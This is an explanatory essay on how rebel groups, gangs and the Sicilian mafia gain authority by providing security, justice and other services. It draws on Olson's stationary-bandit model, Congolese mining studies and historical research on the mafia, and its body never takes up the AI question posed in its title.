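# How rebels and criminals win authority by providing services, and whether an AI could do the same

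## What does it mean for an armed group or a gang to govern?

Rebel armies, drug gangs and militias rule civilians in many countries. They police streets, settle quarrels and collect taxes, and some also run clinics and schools. In the favelas of Rio de Janeiro, the city's informal settlements, a resident with a grievance against a neighbour may take it to the local drug traffickers, who decide the matter and can punish whoever they think is at fault. Arias and Rodrigues (2006), in *The Myth of Personal Security*, found that traffickers punish well-connected and respected residents less readily than people at the margins of community life. Someone who keeps to the local norms can therefore feel fairly safe in an otherwise violent neighbourhood, though Arias and Rodrigues call this feeling a myth.

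Rebels do much the same work. In Nepal, the Maoist insurgents sent a mobile team of judges to villages, and in domestic violence cases the judges consulted the victims before the trial. *New Directions in Rebel Governance Research* (Loyle, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) also describes communist guerrillas in the Philippines who paid for promising students to continue their schooling, and a rebel literacy campaign in what later became Eritrea that reached more than 33,000 women.

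An armed group or gang governs by making rules for a population, enforcing them, and providing goods and services. The favela quarrel involves all three on a small scale. There is a norm about how neighbours should behave and a punishment for breaking it, and the settlement is a service because the resident would otherwise have to go to court or leave the quarrel unsettled. A group can do some of these things without the others. One that hands out food but makes no rules is closer to a charity, and one that enforces a single rule, that people must pay it, may provide nothing in return.

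### Rebels and criminals

Rebels and gangs differ in what they want from the state. Loyle and colleagues define rebels as organised non-state actors who use violence to challenge their state for a political objective. Rebels typically want to take over the government or break away with part of the country. In *Criminal Politics*, Barnes (2017) argues that criminal groups seek neither, even though they have become more involved in the state's politics.

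Lessing (2015) argues in *Logics of Violence in Criminal War* that rebels fight a state to conquer territory and resources that both sides prize, whereas cartels fight it "merely" to constrain what it does and influence its policies. Rebels can hope to win outright, but a cartel either can't win decisively or wouldn't find victory worth having, because it would then have to run the country. Rebel governance therefore means that a group fighting the state governs civilians, while criminal governance means that a criminal organisation imposes rules without trying to take the state's place.

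Because their aims differ, rebels and criminals also tend to differ in how much they govern. Rebels try to govern the whole population of a region. The appendix to Lessing's *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* describes criminal rule as growing in the gaps of state power, and it may cover some matters and leave others alone. Some of those gaps are places, such as the Sicilian hinterland where the Mafia arose. Others are banned trades, in which a cheated buyer cannot go to court. The state still governs outside the gaps. Lessing estimates that tens if not hundreds of millions of people live under some form of criminal governance. Many of them also vote and pay taxes to a state whose police can generally enter the neighbourhood when they choose, though sometimes with violence.

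A group's aims are hard to observe, though, and some groups fit the division badly. Rio's militias break the state's laws, yet they usually include many off-duty or former members of its security forces. According to an article in the Latin American Studies Association's LASA Forum, criminal organisations govern illicit markets and the underworld as well as civilians, and the boundary between a gang's members, its recruits and their families is unclear. Rebels also do not always push the state out. Loyle and colleagues point to the Taliban, who for years worked their way into state services in areas they had not captured. The distinction still matters for what comes later, because a government that wants to end armed rule must deal with rebels who want to replace it, whereas criminal groups generally want to operate in its territory without taking its place.

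### Compliance, legitimacy and loyalty

Complying with an armed group means doing what it demands for any reason, including fear. *Coercive brokers* (Pope and Sampaio, 2024) describes owners of new homes in Minha Casa, Minha Vida, a Brazilian public housing programme, who lived in fear of criminal organisations. Many faced the threat of violence and of expulsion from the homes they had just acquired. An owner who does what the gunmen ask because of that threat complies without consenting.

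Legitimacy is the belief among the governed that a ruler has a right to be obeyed. In Northern Ireland, the Provisional IRA, the republican organisation that fought British rule, policed local crime partly because people in the Nationalist community pressed it to. Such requests suggest that people accept an armed group's right to punish thieves, but they don't prove it. A shopkeeper may turn to gunmen because nobody else will come, without thinking any better of them.

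Loyalty is the willingness to accept risk or hardship for a ruler, such as by hiding its members or refusing to inform on them, and it requires more than believing that the ruler is legitimate. A woman who lets a wounded fighter sleep in her back room while soldiers search the village is loyal, because she risks prison even though nobody has threatened her. Her neighbour may be just as convinced that the rebels have a right to rule, but he is not loyal to them if he gives the soldiers her address once they threaten his son. Armed groups have practical reasons to want loyalty as well as legitimacy. *Gang Rule*, by Lessing, Blattman and colleagues, suggests that gangs could reduce arrests and drug seizures by keeping their neighbourhoods "orderly and loyal".

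Suppose a visitor walks through a neighbourhood that a gang controls and sees no theft, no open complaint and nobody talking to the police. The visitor can infer only that residents comply, because the street would look the same whether they feared the gang, believed in its right to rule, or were ready to go to prison for it.

To learn more, one has to watch what people do when disobeying carries little risk or when obeying requires a large sacrifice. Anonymous informing comes close to the first condition, since the caller runs much less risk than a witness in court. *Inside Criminalized Governance* (Barnes 2025), a study of how gangs rule in Rio, draws on more than 20,000 anonymous denunciations. Lessing likewise notes that residents sometimes inform on a gang to punish it for abusive behaviour. The denunciations don't show what share of residents would inform, and some callers may be rivals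 of the gang. But they do show that people in a city with many outwardly orderly gang territories will turn gang members in when they can do it safely.

Private evasion is another sign. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works on both sides of armed conflicts, studied how civilians cope in Cameroon, Iraq and the Philippines. *Navigating Violence* (2025) lists obeying an armed group's rules, hiding family members and keeping children home from school among their choices. One household can plausibly do all three in the same week.

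A provider is entrenched when nobody can remove it without causing hardship that the people who depend on it will not accept. Suppose that rebels run the only clinic in a district and keep the only record of who owns which field. An army might drive them out within a week, but the clinic would then close and the old land quarrels would start again, and even residents who had never liked the rebels might want them back. Entrenchment requires only that people depend on the provider and have no substitute, whether or not they consider it legitimate or feel loyal to it. A group can also hold a valley for decades without being entrenched in this sense, because no army comes.

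### How many people live under armed groups, and what the groups provide

The widest count comes from the ICRC, which surveys its delegations each year about the armed groups they deal with. Matthew Bamber-Zryd, its adviser on armed groups, reported the 2025 results, the latest as of early October 2026. An estimated 204 million people live in areas that armed groups control or contest, 74 million of them under full control and 130 million in contested areas. In a November 2025 news release, the ICRC said this was 30 million more people than in 2021 and counted 383 armed groups in more than 60 countries.

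Armed groups do not fully govern all of the 130 million people in this figure. The ICRC found that in many contested areas, neither the state nor the armed groups reliably provide health care, education or civil documents. A village chief in Cameroon described life there as "running away from fire, running into water". For many of the 130 million, the problem may be that neither side governs enough.

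The ICRC survey also counts people living under groups that aren't rebels, because the ICRC applies the term "armed group" to any non-state group able to cause violence of humanitarian concern. Only 36% of the groups in the survey are parties to an armed conflict in the legal sense. The regional figures fit the distinction between rebels and criminals fairly well. In the Near and Middle East, 23 million of the 37 million people affected live under full control. In the Americas, 2 million of 35 million do, which is roughly what one would expect where many armed groups are gangs inside a functioning state. This is an inference, however, because Bamber-Zryd gives no separate population figures for rebels and criminal groups.

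Changes in these figures over time deserve some caution. The number of groups fell from over 450 in 2024 to about 380 in 2025, but Bamber-Zryd attributes the drop mainly to better methods, the ICRC's more limited capacity and mergers among groups, not to a real decline in conflict. Changes in method may also account for some of the 30 million people added since 2021. Bamber-Zryd describes the data as a picture of what delegations encounter in their work rather than a comprehensive academic study.

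Of the groups that hold or contest territory, 81% (185 groups) have done so for four years or more, and Bamber-Zryd concludes that most are "deeply entrenched". Duration alone cannot show that residents depend on them. Nor is 81% the chance that a new armed group will hold or contest territory for four years, because a survey taken at one moment is more likely to include long-lived groups than groups that appear and collapse between surveys.

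On what the groups do, the survey gives these figures:

| Activity | Share of armed groups | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Imposing or providing security | 68% | 248 |
| Taxation | 50% | 165 |
| Justice or dispute settlement | 33% | 109 |
| Social support | 27% | 94 |
| Health care | 15% | 49 |
| Education | 13% | 33 |
| Public utilities | 9% | 25 |
| Legal documents | 4% | 15 |

The percentages are not all calculated from the same total. If 248 groups are 68%, the total is about 365; if 165 are 50%, it is 330; and if 33 are 13%, it is only about 250. Perhaps delegations could not answer every question for every group, though Bamber-Zryd gives no reason. The ranking is the same whether by percentage or by count.

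Armed groups commonly perform functions that rest on force but rarely provide welfare. Twice as many groups tax people as support those in need, at least by the percentages, and a group is about five times as likely to police a population as to teach its children. The table's top category combines groups that *provide* security with groups that *impose* it, a difference that would matter a great deal to residents. The survey's broadest finding is similarly mixed. It reports that 85% of groups (328) offer public services, provide or impose security, or extract taxes, so a group that only takes money at a roadblock would count.

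Those 328 groups outnumber the 230 that control or contest territory, which means nearly a hundred tax, police or serve civilians without doing either. But Bamber-Zryd reports that the more complex services typically come from groups with long-established territorial control. This could be because clinics and schools help armed groups stay in place, or because a group needs years of relative safety before it can staff a school, and a single year's survey cannot separate the two explanations.

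### How the research field grew

Decades before scholars took up the subject, the guerrilla leaders Mao Zedong and Che Guevara both regarded institutions for civilians as a way to win their support. Much academic writing on weak states treated areas beyond a government's reach as "ungoverned spaces", which left little to study in them apart from violence. Zachariah Mampilly's *Rebel Rulers* (2011) did much to make insurgent governments a subject of comparative research. In 2015 Mampilly, Ana Arjona and Nelson Kasfir edited a volume on rebel governance, in which Kasfir limited the term to cases with territorial control, a resident population, and violence or the threat of it. In her 2016 book on Colombia, Arjona distinguished rebelocracy, in which an armed group rules broadly over civilian life, from aliocracy, in which it handles only security and taxes.

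Research on gangs developed separately from research on rebels. Political scientists had mostly ignored organised crime because they did not regard criminal groups as political. Barnes criticised this in 2017 and argued for studying criminal violence together with other organised violence. Lessing took the comparison with rebels further in his work on criminal governance.

By 2021 Loyle and colleagues thought that the study of rebels relied too heavily on the few groups that looked most like states, such as the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and the National Resistance Movement in Uganda. They argued that rebels and states often govern the same people at once, so one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Rebels sometimes gain power by accepting limits on it, for example by holding elections that could go against them. They can also govern without holding territory, through travelling courts,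 online networks or an office abroad. The leader of the Free Aceh Movement, which fought for secession from Indonesia, ran his government from Sweden for most of the war. The effects of rebel rule also outlast the war. In Northern Ireland, the paramilitaries' punishment attacks still affected support for the police and the courts two decades after the 1998 peace agreement.

Loyle and colleagues doubt that every armed group seeks legitimacy, which earlier work tended to treat as the purpose of rebel governance. Courts and village committees also help a group gather information and control people, and a group that does not rely heavily on civilian support may prefer to spend its money on watching civilians and enforcing its orders.

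## When does a bandit start to act like a state?

Greed alone can lead an armed group to govern. The economist Mancur Olson came to this view after reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who divided up China in the 1920s. The warlords taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, yet most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army he defeated. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asked why people would prefer a thief who stayed to one who robbed them and moved on.

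Olson argued that a roving bandit takes all he can carry, because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves. Farmers who expect this plant little, and soon there is little to steal. A bandit who holds the territory and keeps other thieves out can collect again next year, so he gains by leaving farmers enough to make planting worthwhile. He also gains by preventing murder and theft among the people who pay him, and by funding anything else that raises their income enough for the extra tax to cover its cost. Olson called him a stationary bandit and compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

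McGuire and Olson (1998) developed the argument into a formal model in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, first published in 1996. In their model, the ruler chooses a tax rate and how much to spend on public goods, and output depends on both.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a valley's yearly output is 20(1 − t)√G, where t is the tax rate and G is what the ruler spends on order. The (1 − t) means people produce less as the tax rises, and the square root means the first patrols raise output more than later ones.

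The ruler keeps his tax revenue minus his spending on order, which is 20t(1 − t)√G − G. His best tax rate is 1/2 however much he spends, because t(1 − t) is largest there. That leaves him 5√G − G, which is largest when G = 6.25. Output is then 25 and tax is 12.5, so he keeps 6.25 a year after spending and the residents keep 12.5.

He stops spending at 6.25 because one more unit of order would raise output by two units, and he would collect only one of them. By Olson's general rule, a ruler who receives a third of any extra income stops when the last unit he spends adds three units to output. If the ruler in the valley spent all his tax revenue on order, the same 50% rate would pay for G = 25. Output would double to 50, and residents would keep 25. They may be much better off with him than with roving bandits, but they still lose a lot of income because he spends less on order to make a profit.

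He may also be tempted to seize the whole harvest of 25 once people have planted in the expectation of a 50% tax. After the 6.25 he has already spent on order, that would leave him 18.75, three times his usual yearly gain. But he can do it only once, because a tax of 100% yields nothing when people expect it. If he gives each year a weight of δ relative to the year before, staying and taxing at 50% is worth 6.25/(1 − δ) to him. He stays only if this is at least 18.75, which requires δ to be at least two thirds.

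A low δ can reflect insecurity as well as impatience. Even a perfectly patient ruler would seize the harvest if he thought he had a more than one-in-three chance of losing the valley each year. Olson recognised that an autocrat with no reason to care about future output has the incentives of a roving bandit, and that his promises to behave otherwise are hard to believe because no court can enforce them.

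### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

Armed groups rarely publish statistics on their early years, which makes the theory hard to test. For *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) reconstructed the year-by-year history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites from 1995 to 2013. They were in North and South Kivu, two provinces where the Congolese government had lost control of large areas. His surveyors spent a week in each village. They trained local people to compile its history, interviewed six to eight randomly chosen households in private, and then compared the accounts. Some of the data rely on memories more than a decade old, although the mineral prices in his main analysis come from American records.

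The test relies on coltan, an ore used in electronics, being bulkier and harder to hide than gold. Porters carry coltan out of the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms. A gold miner typically finds between a tenth of a gram and ten grams a day, and can swallow it. Gunmen at a roadblock can therefore tax coltan easily but will miss most of the gold.

Coltan and gold both had price booms that Congolese armed groups did not cause. In 2000, demand linked to Sony's PlayStation 2 pushed the price of coltan from $90 to $590 per kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose after 2006 as investors looked for a safe asset, reaching up to six times its earlier level by 2012.

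The coltan boom brought violence. The share of coltan municipalities that came under attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points in gold areas. But armed groups also settled at the coltan mines, where they set up customs posts and provided protection. They settled mainly near airstrips, because coltan leaves the region by plane. When the price of gold rose, they settled in the villages where miners' families spent their income. There they sold permits to work at the mines, taxed food markets and set up offices to collect the money.

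The effects were moderate. A doubling of the American coltan price raised a combined measure of taxation, armed control and protection at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations. A doubling of the gold price raised a similar measure of control and protection in the villages by 0.33 standard deviations. Both results support Olson's claim that bandits settle where settling pays. They also suggest that wealth people can hide leads to more elaborate government, because the ruler has to find other things to tax. In the villages near coltan mines, the coltan boom instead led armed groups to dismantle their tax and justice offices, probably because a roadblock at the mine brought in more money for less work.

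The comparison between the minerals is weakened by the fact that different groups were active in each boom. Members of the Congolese army who ran illegal rackets were absent during the coltan boom, but they drove much of the move into gold villages. Some of the contrast may therefore come from differences between the groups rather than the minerals. The finding about village tax offices is more reliable, because it grew stronger when Sánchez de la Sierra compared each organisation with itself over time.

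He also asked whether villagers gained, using cattle purchases, weddings and the arrival of migrants as signs of prosperity. Household welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher when a militia ruled the village and 0.32 higher under members of the army. It was no higher under external groups, meaning those that represented foreign ethnic interests. Bandits may have chosen villages that were already doing well, so he made a second estimate using a 2003 peace agreement that led many groups to withdraw. The estimated benefit of militia rule rose to 0.71, while the main estimate for external groups was indistinguishable from zero.

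External groups provided security at the mines in 62% of the years they were present, about as often as the militias, and ran tax offices as often as the regional militias did. A group's services are therefore a poor guide to whether residents are better off. Sánchez de la Sierra suggests that militias and the army did more good because their mission included the population's well-being.

Shared ethnicity is a limited explanation for the welfare gain, which came mainly from the larger regional militias. Households regarded those militias as legitimate in only 20% of episodes, so an armed group can apparently make people richer without convincing them that it has a right to rule. In village militias, 93% of members had the same ethnicity as the village chief, and households regarded these militias as legitimate in 75% of episodes. The village militias showed no clear welfare gain, though there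 were only 112 cases to study.

### War and the making of European states

Olson's ruler provides order because order raises output. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, argues instead that rulers built states by fighting their rivals, without needing to intend it. A European lord who wanted to defeat his neighbours needed soldiers, food and money. To get them he had to tax people regularly, which meant disarming local lords who might stop him. He also needed tax collectors, courts and account keepers, many of which remained after the war. The Tudors broke up the private armies of England's great lords and razed their fortresses, and Richelieu began a similar campaign in France in the 1620s. British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, and Tilly notes that taxes in Europe rarely fell back to their old level after a war.

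Tilly and Olson disagree about what the governed can do. In Olson's model, people respond to a high tax by producing less. He thought they were unlikely to overthrow the ruler, because each rebel would bear the full risk and receive only a small share of the benefit. Tilly argues that ordinary people who resisted vigorously won guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. If Tilly is right, a ruler's restraint depends partly on how strongly his subjects can resist.

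Tilly said his own essay contained "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". He also pointed out that most attempts to build a European state failed, so the survivors are a poor guide to what will happen to an ordinary warlord. The Congolese evidence is a better test of cause and effect, but it covers less than twenty years and shows armed groups taking on some of a state's functions without becoming states.

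One of those groups, the NDC-R, was acting much like a state by September 2017. It taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages and had 2,377 fighters and administrators, or roughly one for every sixteen taxpayers. According to Sánchez de la Sierra, it conducted censuses, punished theft and tax evasion, and had its own anthem.

### What keeps bandits predatory

Short time horizons are the best-documented obstacle to bandits acting like states. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues studied what happened when a military operation made it impossible for Congolese rebels to tax villages. An earlier version, *On the Ends of the State*, reports that by 2009 these groups were taxing, administering and protecting remote villages. After the operation, the same groups violently plundered those villages, as the worked example predicts when δ falls below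 two thirds. A government can therefore make people less safe by weakening a bandit's hold without removing him.

Negotiating with the rebels avoided the plunder, but Henn and colleagues found that it damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

Rival groups can overtax the same people even if they all plan to stay. Suppose two groups tax the same valley and neither can evict the other. If spending on order stays at 6.25 and each group sets the best rate for itself given the other's, each charges one third, ignoring the damage its tax does to the other's revenue. Residents then pay two thirds of their output instead of half. Output falls from 25 to about 16.7, and the two groups together collect about 11.1, less than the 12.5 that one would have collected alone. But rivalry can also restrain taxes if people can choose which ruler to pay. The NDC-R, for example,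 charged businesses 10% of their turnover to compete with the state's rate.

Outside funding weakens the link between a ruler's income and his subjects' prosperity. Tilly observed that in the twentieth century it became common for one state to give, lend or sell another the means of war. The recipient could then survive without building its own capacity to fight. Real rulers have a limited number of gunmen and administrators, and they may send them wherever money is easiest to get. The armed groups that closed village offices during the coltan boom seem to have done this, although their easy money came from a mine, not a foreign patron. The simple model has no such limit, so a subsidy would change nothing in it, because even a rich ruler would still clear 6.25 from the valley.

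Some rulers settle in one place but remain predatory. External groups made up 37% of the stationary bandits in the Congolese villages but carried out 60% of the recorded attacks on those villages. Olson's theory can explain a harsh ruler, since it predicts that he will take as much as he can without reducing his own revenue. It has more difficulty explaining violence that destroys the tax base. One reason may be that the model treats the ruler as a single person. *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (McGuire 2015) makes this simplification explicit in a later version of the model, in which the king has no internal conflicts to manage and spends nothing on staying in power. A real commander has to pay his fighters, watch for traitors and stop his men from looting for themselves.

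### From Idlib to Damascus

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist armed group that grew out of Jabhat al-Nusra, went from governing a region of Syria to governing the country. In 2017 it set up the Salvation Government to run civilian affairs in Idlib, in the north-west. In December 2024 it led the offensive that overthrew President Bashar al-Assad, and its leader, Ahmad al-Sharaa, became interim president.

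Olson's theory suggests that taking Damascus should have given the group a reason to protect Syrians everywhere, because it could now tax them all. The group's record has been uneven. During fighting between the new government's forces and other groups on the coast and in the southern province of Sweida, revenge attacks killed hundreds of Alawite and Druze civilians. A stationary bandit gains nothing from killing his taxpayers, but sectarian hatred can outweigh the desire for revenue, and a leader who recognizes the lost revenue may not control everyone who fights on his side.

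The new government also had to deal with armed rivals, a task Tilly regarded as the core of state making. The largest rival was the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces, or SDF. In January 2026, talks on merging the SDF into the national army stalled, and fighting broke out in three mainly Kurdish neighbourhoods of Aleppo. Government forces captured the neighbourhoods within days. At least 23 people died and more than 140,000 fled.

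This time the army opened corridors for civilians before it went in. A month later, the Associated Press visited Sheikh Maqsoud, one of the neighbourhoods (*A Kurdish-majority neighborhood in Syria recovers from clashes with hope for the future*, Arab News, 2026). One resident estimated that 90% of people had returned, and a former member of the SDF-affiliated police said the new security forces "treated us well". Al-Sharaa had also issued a decree that recognised Kurdish as a national language and restored citizenship to tens of thousands of Kurds. By mid-February the ceasefire was holding and the two sides had made progress on integration.

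These signs are encouraging, but they come from a few residents who spoke soon after government troops took over their streets. They also said they had become poorer. Many had worked for the SDF-affiliated local authorities and lost their jobs when the government took control.

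## When is protection a service and when is it extortion?

A ruler who taxes a valley and keeps thieves out gives residents something for their money, even if he charges far more than the service costs him. Protection means that a private holder of force sells or imposes security for people, property or contracts. Extortion means taking payment under threat and giving only relief from that threat in return. A shopkeeper who pays a gangster every month may not know whether he is buying protection or being extorted, because he cannot see what would happen to his shop if the gangster went away.

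Much of the research on this question concerns Sicily. In *Sicilian Mafia*, the sociologist Gambetta (1993) treats the mafia as an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection. His essay *Mafia* (Gambetta 2000) explains why people wanted to buy it. From at least the sixteenth century, Sicilians could not rely on fair courts or the protection of the law. Distrust then spread to trade, because people who could not enforce a contract had to worry about everyone they dealt with. A man with a reputation for violence could sell them protection against being cheated, which gave them a reason to trust one another.

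### A horse market in Naples

Gambetta's main example is a coachman in Naples who complained in 1863 that the horse he had just bought slipped on slopes, took fright at bells and had crashed into a flock of sheep. A member of the Camorra, the Neapolitan counterpart of the mafia, used to check sales in the horse market and took a tip from both buyers and sellers. The man was now in jail, and the coachman missed him and called him "a great gentleman".

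A made-up example illustrates what such a guarantor adds. Suppose a good horse is worth 100 lire to a buyer and 70 to its owner, a bad horse is worth 20 to anybody, and half the horses for sale are bad. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 60, the average of 100 and 20. No owner of a good horse will sell for that, so only bad horses are sold. If a guarantor whom sellers are afraid to cheat vouches for a good horse, it can sell for 85. The guarantor can take 10 lire from each side and leave both 5 lire better off.

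The guarantor would lose most of this income if the market became honest. If nine horses in ten were good, a buyer would pay up to 92 lire for a horse he knew nothing about, and owners of good horses would sell without a guarantee. The guarantor's word would then add at most 8 lire to a sale, compared with 30 before, and it would add nothing if there were no bad horses.

The coachman also mentioned that the same man had helped him sell a blind horse as a good one the year before. Gambetta offers two explanations. The buyer may have been a stranger whose single purchase was not worth protecting. Or the guarantor may have wanted to remind everyone what happened to people who bought without him, a practice Gambetta calls "regulated injections of distrust". The story shows that the guarantor could protect one man by helping him cheat another, but it doesn't prove that he spread distrust on purpose,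 since it fits both explanations.

Gambetta also asks why a guarantor would not vouch for every seller and collect a fee from each. Sellers could stop paying and still benefit from the market's good name. The guarantor would also struggle to watch every sale, and a bad horse sold behind his back would damage his reputation. Most importantly, buyers might credit the sellers' own honesty and decide they no longer needed the guarantor.

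The protector therefore tends to vouch for a few sellers at the expense of the rest. A seller tips him partly to be trusted and partly to be chosen over rivals. Those rivals gain little by offering better horses at lower prices, so they have to find their own protector or become violent themselves. Gambetta blames this competition for some of southern Italy's high murder rates, poor goods and lost trade, even though each person who bought protection was acting sensibly.

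### Lemons and sulphur

If Gambetta is right that the mafia sold protection, it should have appeared where people had valuable property and no reliable law. Several economists have tested this by looking at what Sicily exported.

Dimico, Isopi and Olsson (2017) studied the Sicilian lemon trade in *Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*. Demand for lemons rose after James Lind, a British naval surgeon, showed in the eighteenth century that citrus fruit cured scurvy. Exports of lemon juice from the port of Messina grew from 740 barrels in 1837 to about 20,700 in 1850. The mayor of one Sicilian town reported that a thousand lemon trees cost 2,000 lire a year and brought a profit of 14,000, while a thousand vines cost 60 lire and brought a profit of 50.

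Lemon growers were also easy to rob. Their trees needed watering every week and took years to become fully productive, so a grower had a lot to lose. A thief could pick a few hundred ripe lemons in one night. Mafiosi guarded the groves and helped enforce contracts between growers and the brokers who supplied exporters. When the two sides agreed a sale, they put a fruit on top of the gate to show that the deal was done and the mafia protected the grove.

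Dimico and colleagues measured where the mafia was active using a parliamentary inquiry of 1881–1886, which asked local judges to name the most common crime in their districts and its causes. Judges named the mafia in about 51 of the 143 towns in the sample. They were about 20 percentage points more likely to do so in towns where citrus was a main crop, after allowing for other crops and farm size.

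The mafia might have influenced what farmers planted, so Dimico and colleagues made a second estimate based on frost, which kills lemon trees and was beyond the mafia's control. The effect of citrus rose to about 54 percentage points. This estimate assumes that frost affected the mafia only through lemons. But mild coastal towns probably differed from cold mountain towns in other ways that mattered to criminals, such as their trade and wealth. The climate records also come from 1961–1990, so the estimate assumes that the pattern of frost was much the same a century earlier.

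Sulphur was another valuable export, and by 1893 Sicily produced up to 83% of the world's supply. In *Poor Institutions, Rich Mines*, Buonanno, Durante and colleagues describe mines where workers settled disputes by force. Employers usually paid miners once a week for what they had dug, and a day's output was worth two or three times a day's wage, so each miner had to guard his pile from the others. In 1883 the authorities uncovered the Brotherhood of Favara, a mafia-type organisation in the sulphur district. A court later convicted 107 of its members, 72 of whom worked in the sulphur industry.

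Buonanno and colleagues compared the number of sulphur mines in each municipality with a rating of the mafia's presence there. The ratings came from Antonino Cutrera, a police official who in 1900 graded 285 municipalities from 0 (none) to 3 (high). In the simplest comparison, about 30 extra mines went with a rating one step higher, and having at least one mine went with a rating about half a step higher than having none. The link also held between municipalities in the same department, an area small enough to have much the same courts and police.

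Buonanno and colleagues found no sign that the mafia was more common where land suited citrus, but Dimico and colleagues found a link even when they used Cutrera's ratings. One reason for the difference may be that Buonanno and colleagues compared places within 24 small departments. If nearly every town in a department could grow lemons, or none could, comparing those towns would show little effect even if lemons mattered across the island. Buonanno and colleagues also argue that several studies based on the parliamentary inquiry, including an earlier version of Dimico and colleagues' study, wrongly used judges' reports on whole districts as reports on single towns.

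The case for sulphur is somewhat stronger because nobody could choose where the deposits lay, and the mines had mattered little to the economy before the nineteenth century. But sulphur can't explain the mafia around Palermo, where the lemon groves were. The two exports may have attracted the mafia to different parts of the island.

Neither study can show whether the mafia was protecting people or extorting from them, because a town with rich exports has both more to guard and more to steal. Buonanno and colleagues accept this and describe protection and extortion as two sides of the same coin. Dimico and colleagues write that protection "easily slipped into extortion" and assume that mafiosi eventually took so much that growers were almost indifferent between keeping and abandoning their groves. Even then, the mafia would have been most common in lemon towns. To separate protection from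 extortion, we would need to know how much growers paid the mafia and how much they would have lost to thieves if they hadn't paid.

### When one guard sends thieves next door

Protection can also make people worse off even when the guard does what he promised. In the economist Bandiera's model of nineteenth-century Sicily, each landowner gains by buying protection, but landowners as a group may lose because a guard at one grove may only send the thieves to the next.

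Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are ten lemon growers and thieves raid two groves a year, taking 50 lire of fruit each time. Each grower can expect to lose 10 lire a year. A guard offers to protect any grove for 8 lire, and the first grower accepts. The thieves now have nine groves to choose from, so the other growers have even more reason to pay, and soon all ten do. At this point the growers are better off, because they pay 80 lire in total to avoid losses of 100.

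The guard then raises his price to 40 lire. Any grower who stopped paying would own the only unguarded grove and could expect to lose at least 50 lire to theft, so they all pay. The growers now spend 400 lire a year to prevent thefts that used to cost them 100. They would all gain by dismissing the guard together, but nobody wants to be the first to stop paying. The guard has threatened no one, and each grower receives what he paid for.

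Dimico and colleagues describe something like this on Sicily's large estates. The tenants who managed the estates hired armed guards, often former brigands, who could keep their old companions away. Landowners who could not afford a guard became the brigands' targets and had to pay to get their stolen livestock back. Hiring these guards for the richer estates probably put the poorer ones in more danger.

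Bandiera's explanation for where the mafia appeared has less support. It predicts more mafia where land was divided among many owners, since more owners would compete for protection, and she found this pattern in 70 places in western Sicily. Buonanno and colleagues did not find it across the whole island. Dimico and colleagues found more mafia in towns where government policies had helped break up large estates, but no clear link with how finely the land was actually divided. They suggest the break-up may have mattered because it left the feudal barons' armed guards out of work and free to sell their services to others.

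### The drought of 1893

Some Sicilian landowners wanted protection from their own workers. In the early 1890s peasants began to join the Fasci, a socialist movement that demanded higher wages, longer leases, land redistribution and lower taxes on basic foods. A severe drought in the spring of 1893 cut harvests to about half their usual size, and by the end of the year the movement had hundreds of thousands of members.

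The landowners asked the government to send the army, and when it hesitated, they turned to the mafia, whose men often worked as rural guards (Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca 2020, *Weak States*). In Giardinello, a small town near Palermo, peasants held a rally against local taxes and the rural guards. As they were leaving, shots from the mayor's house killed five of them. In January 1894 the government banned the Fasci and arrested their leaders.

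Acemoglu and colleagues used rainfall to test whether the peasant movement, the Fasci, caused the mafia to spread. A strong mafia could stop peasants from organising, so the researchers could not simply compare towns with and without the Fasci. The drought led peasants to organise but was unrelated to local criminals. Among 245 municipalities, one with a severe drought was 35 percentage points more likely to have a peasant league than one where the rains had been fairly good.

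They then estimated that a peasant league raised Cutrera's mafia rating in 1900 by about 1.5 steps on his scale of 0 to 3. By their calculation, up to 38% of the mafia's strength across Sicily that year may have come from its use against the peasants. Rainfall before and after the crisis had no similar effect, which supports their view that the drought mattered because it came just as the peasants were organising.

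The exact size of the effect is less certain because the statistical link between rainfall and the peasant leagues was fairly weak in the version that accounts for the most other differences between towns. Cutrera's ratings also relied on his personal judgement. He refused to base them on crime figures, arguing that the mafia did not always commit crimes and that other people committed the same kinds of crime.

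The drought study mostly explains how the mafia spread, while the work on lemons and sulphur concerns where it began. By 1885 the mafia was already well established in Palermo and some mining towns, and it expanded into the countryside later. The drought also shows why it matters who pays for protection. The landowners got a real service for their money, because the gunmen helped defeat a movement that threatened their incomes, while the peasants, who bought nothing from the mafia, suffered most of its violence.

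### What the mafia did to local government

Acemoglu and colleagues also used the drought to estimate the harm the mafia did later. Where the drought had led to a stronger mafia, literacy was lower and public goods were poorer in the 1910s and 1920s, effects the researchers describe as large. In the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, the effects on schooling and public services were weaker, and many were only marginally significant.

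The damage to political competition lasted longer. In early twentieth-century elections, votes in towns with a strong mafia were much more concentrated on a few candidates, and the pattern was still strong decades later. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that mafiosi stopped some candidates from campaigning or arranged in advance who would win. Accounts from the period describe armed men stopping voters outside polling stations and walking them to the booth.

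These estimates assume that the drought harmed towns only by strengthening the mafia. Acemoglu and colleagues support this by showing that the affected towns were not already worse off before 1893, and that rainfall in other years did not predict later outcomes. But the drought also led to mass protests, which the state put down with soldiers, arrests and a curfew. That repression could have discouraged opposition candidates for years, even in towns with no mafia. The evidence that the mafia weakened local government is good, but some of the measured harm may have come from the state's repression.

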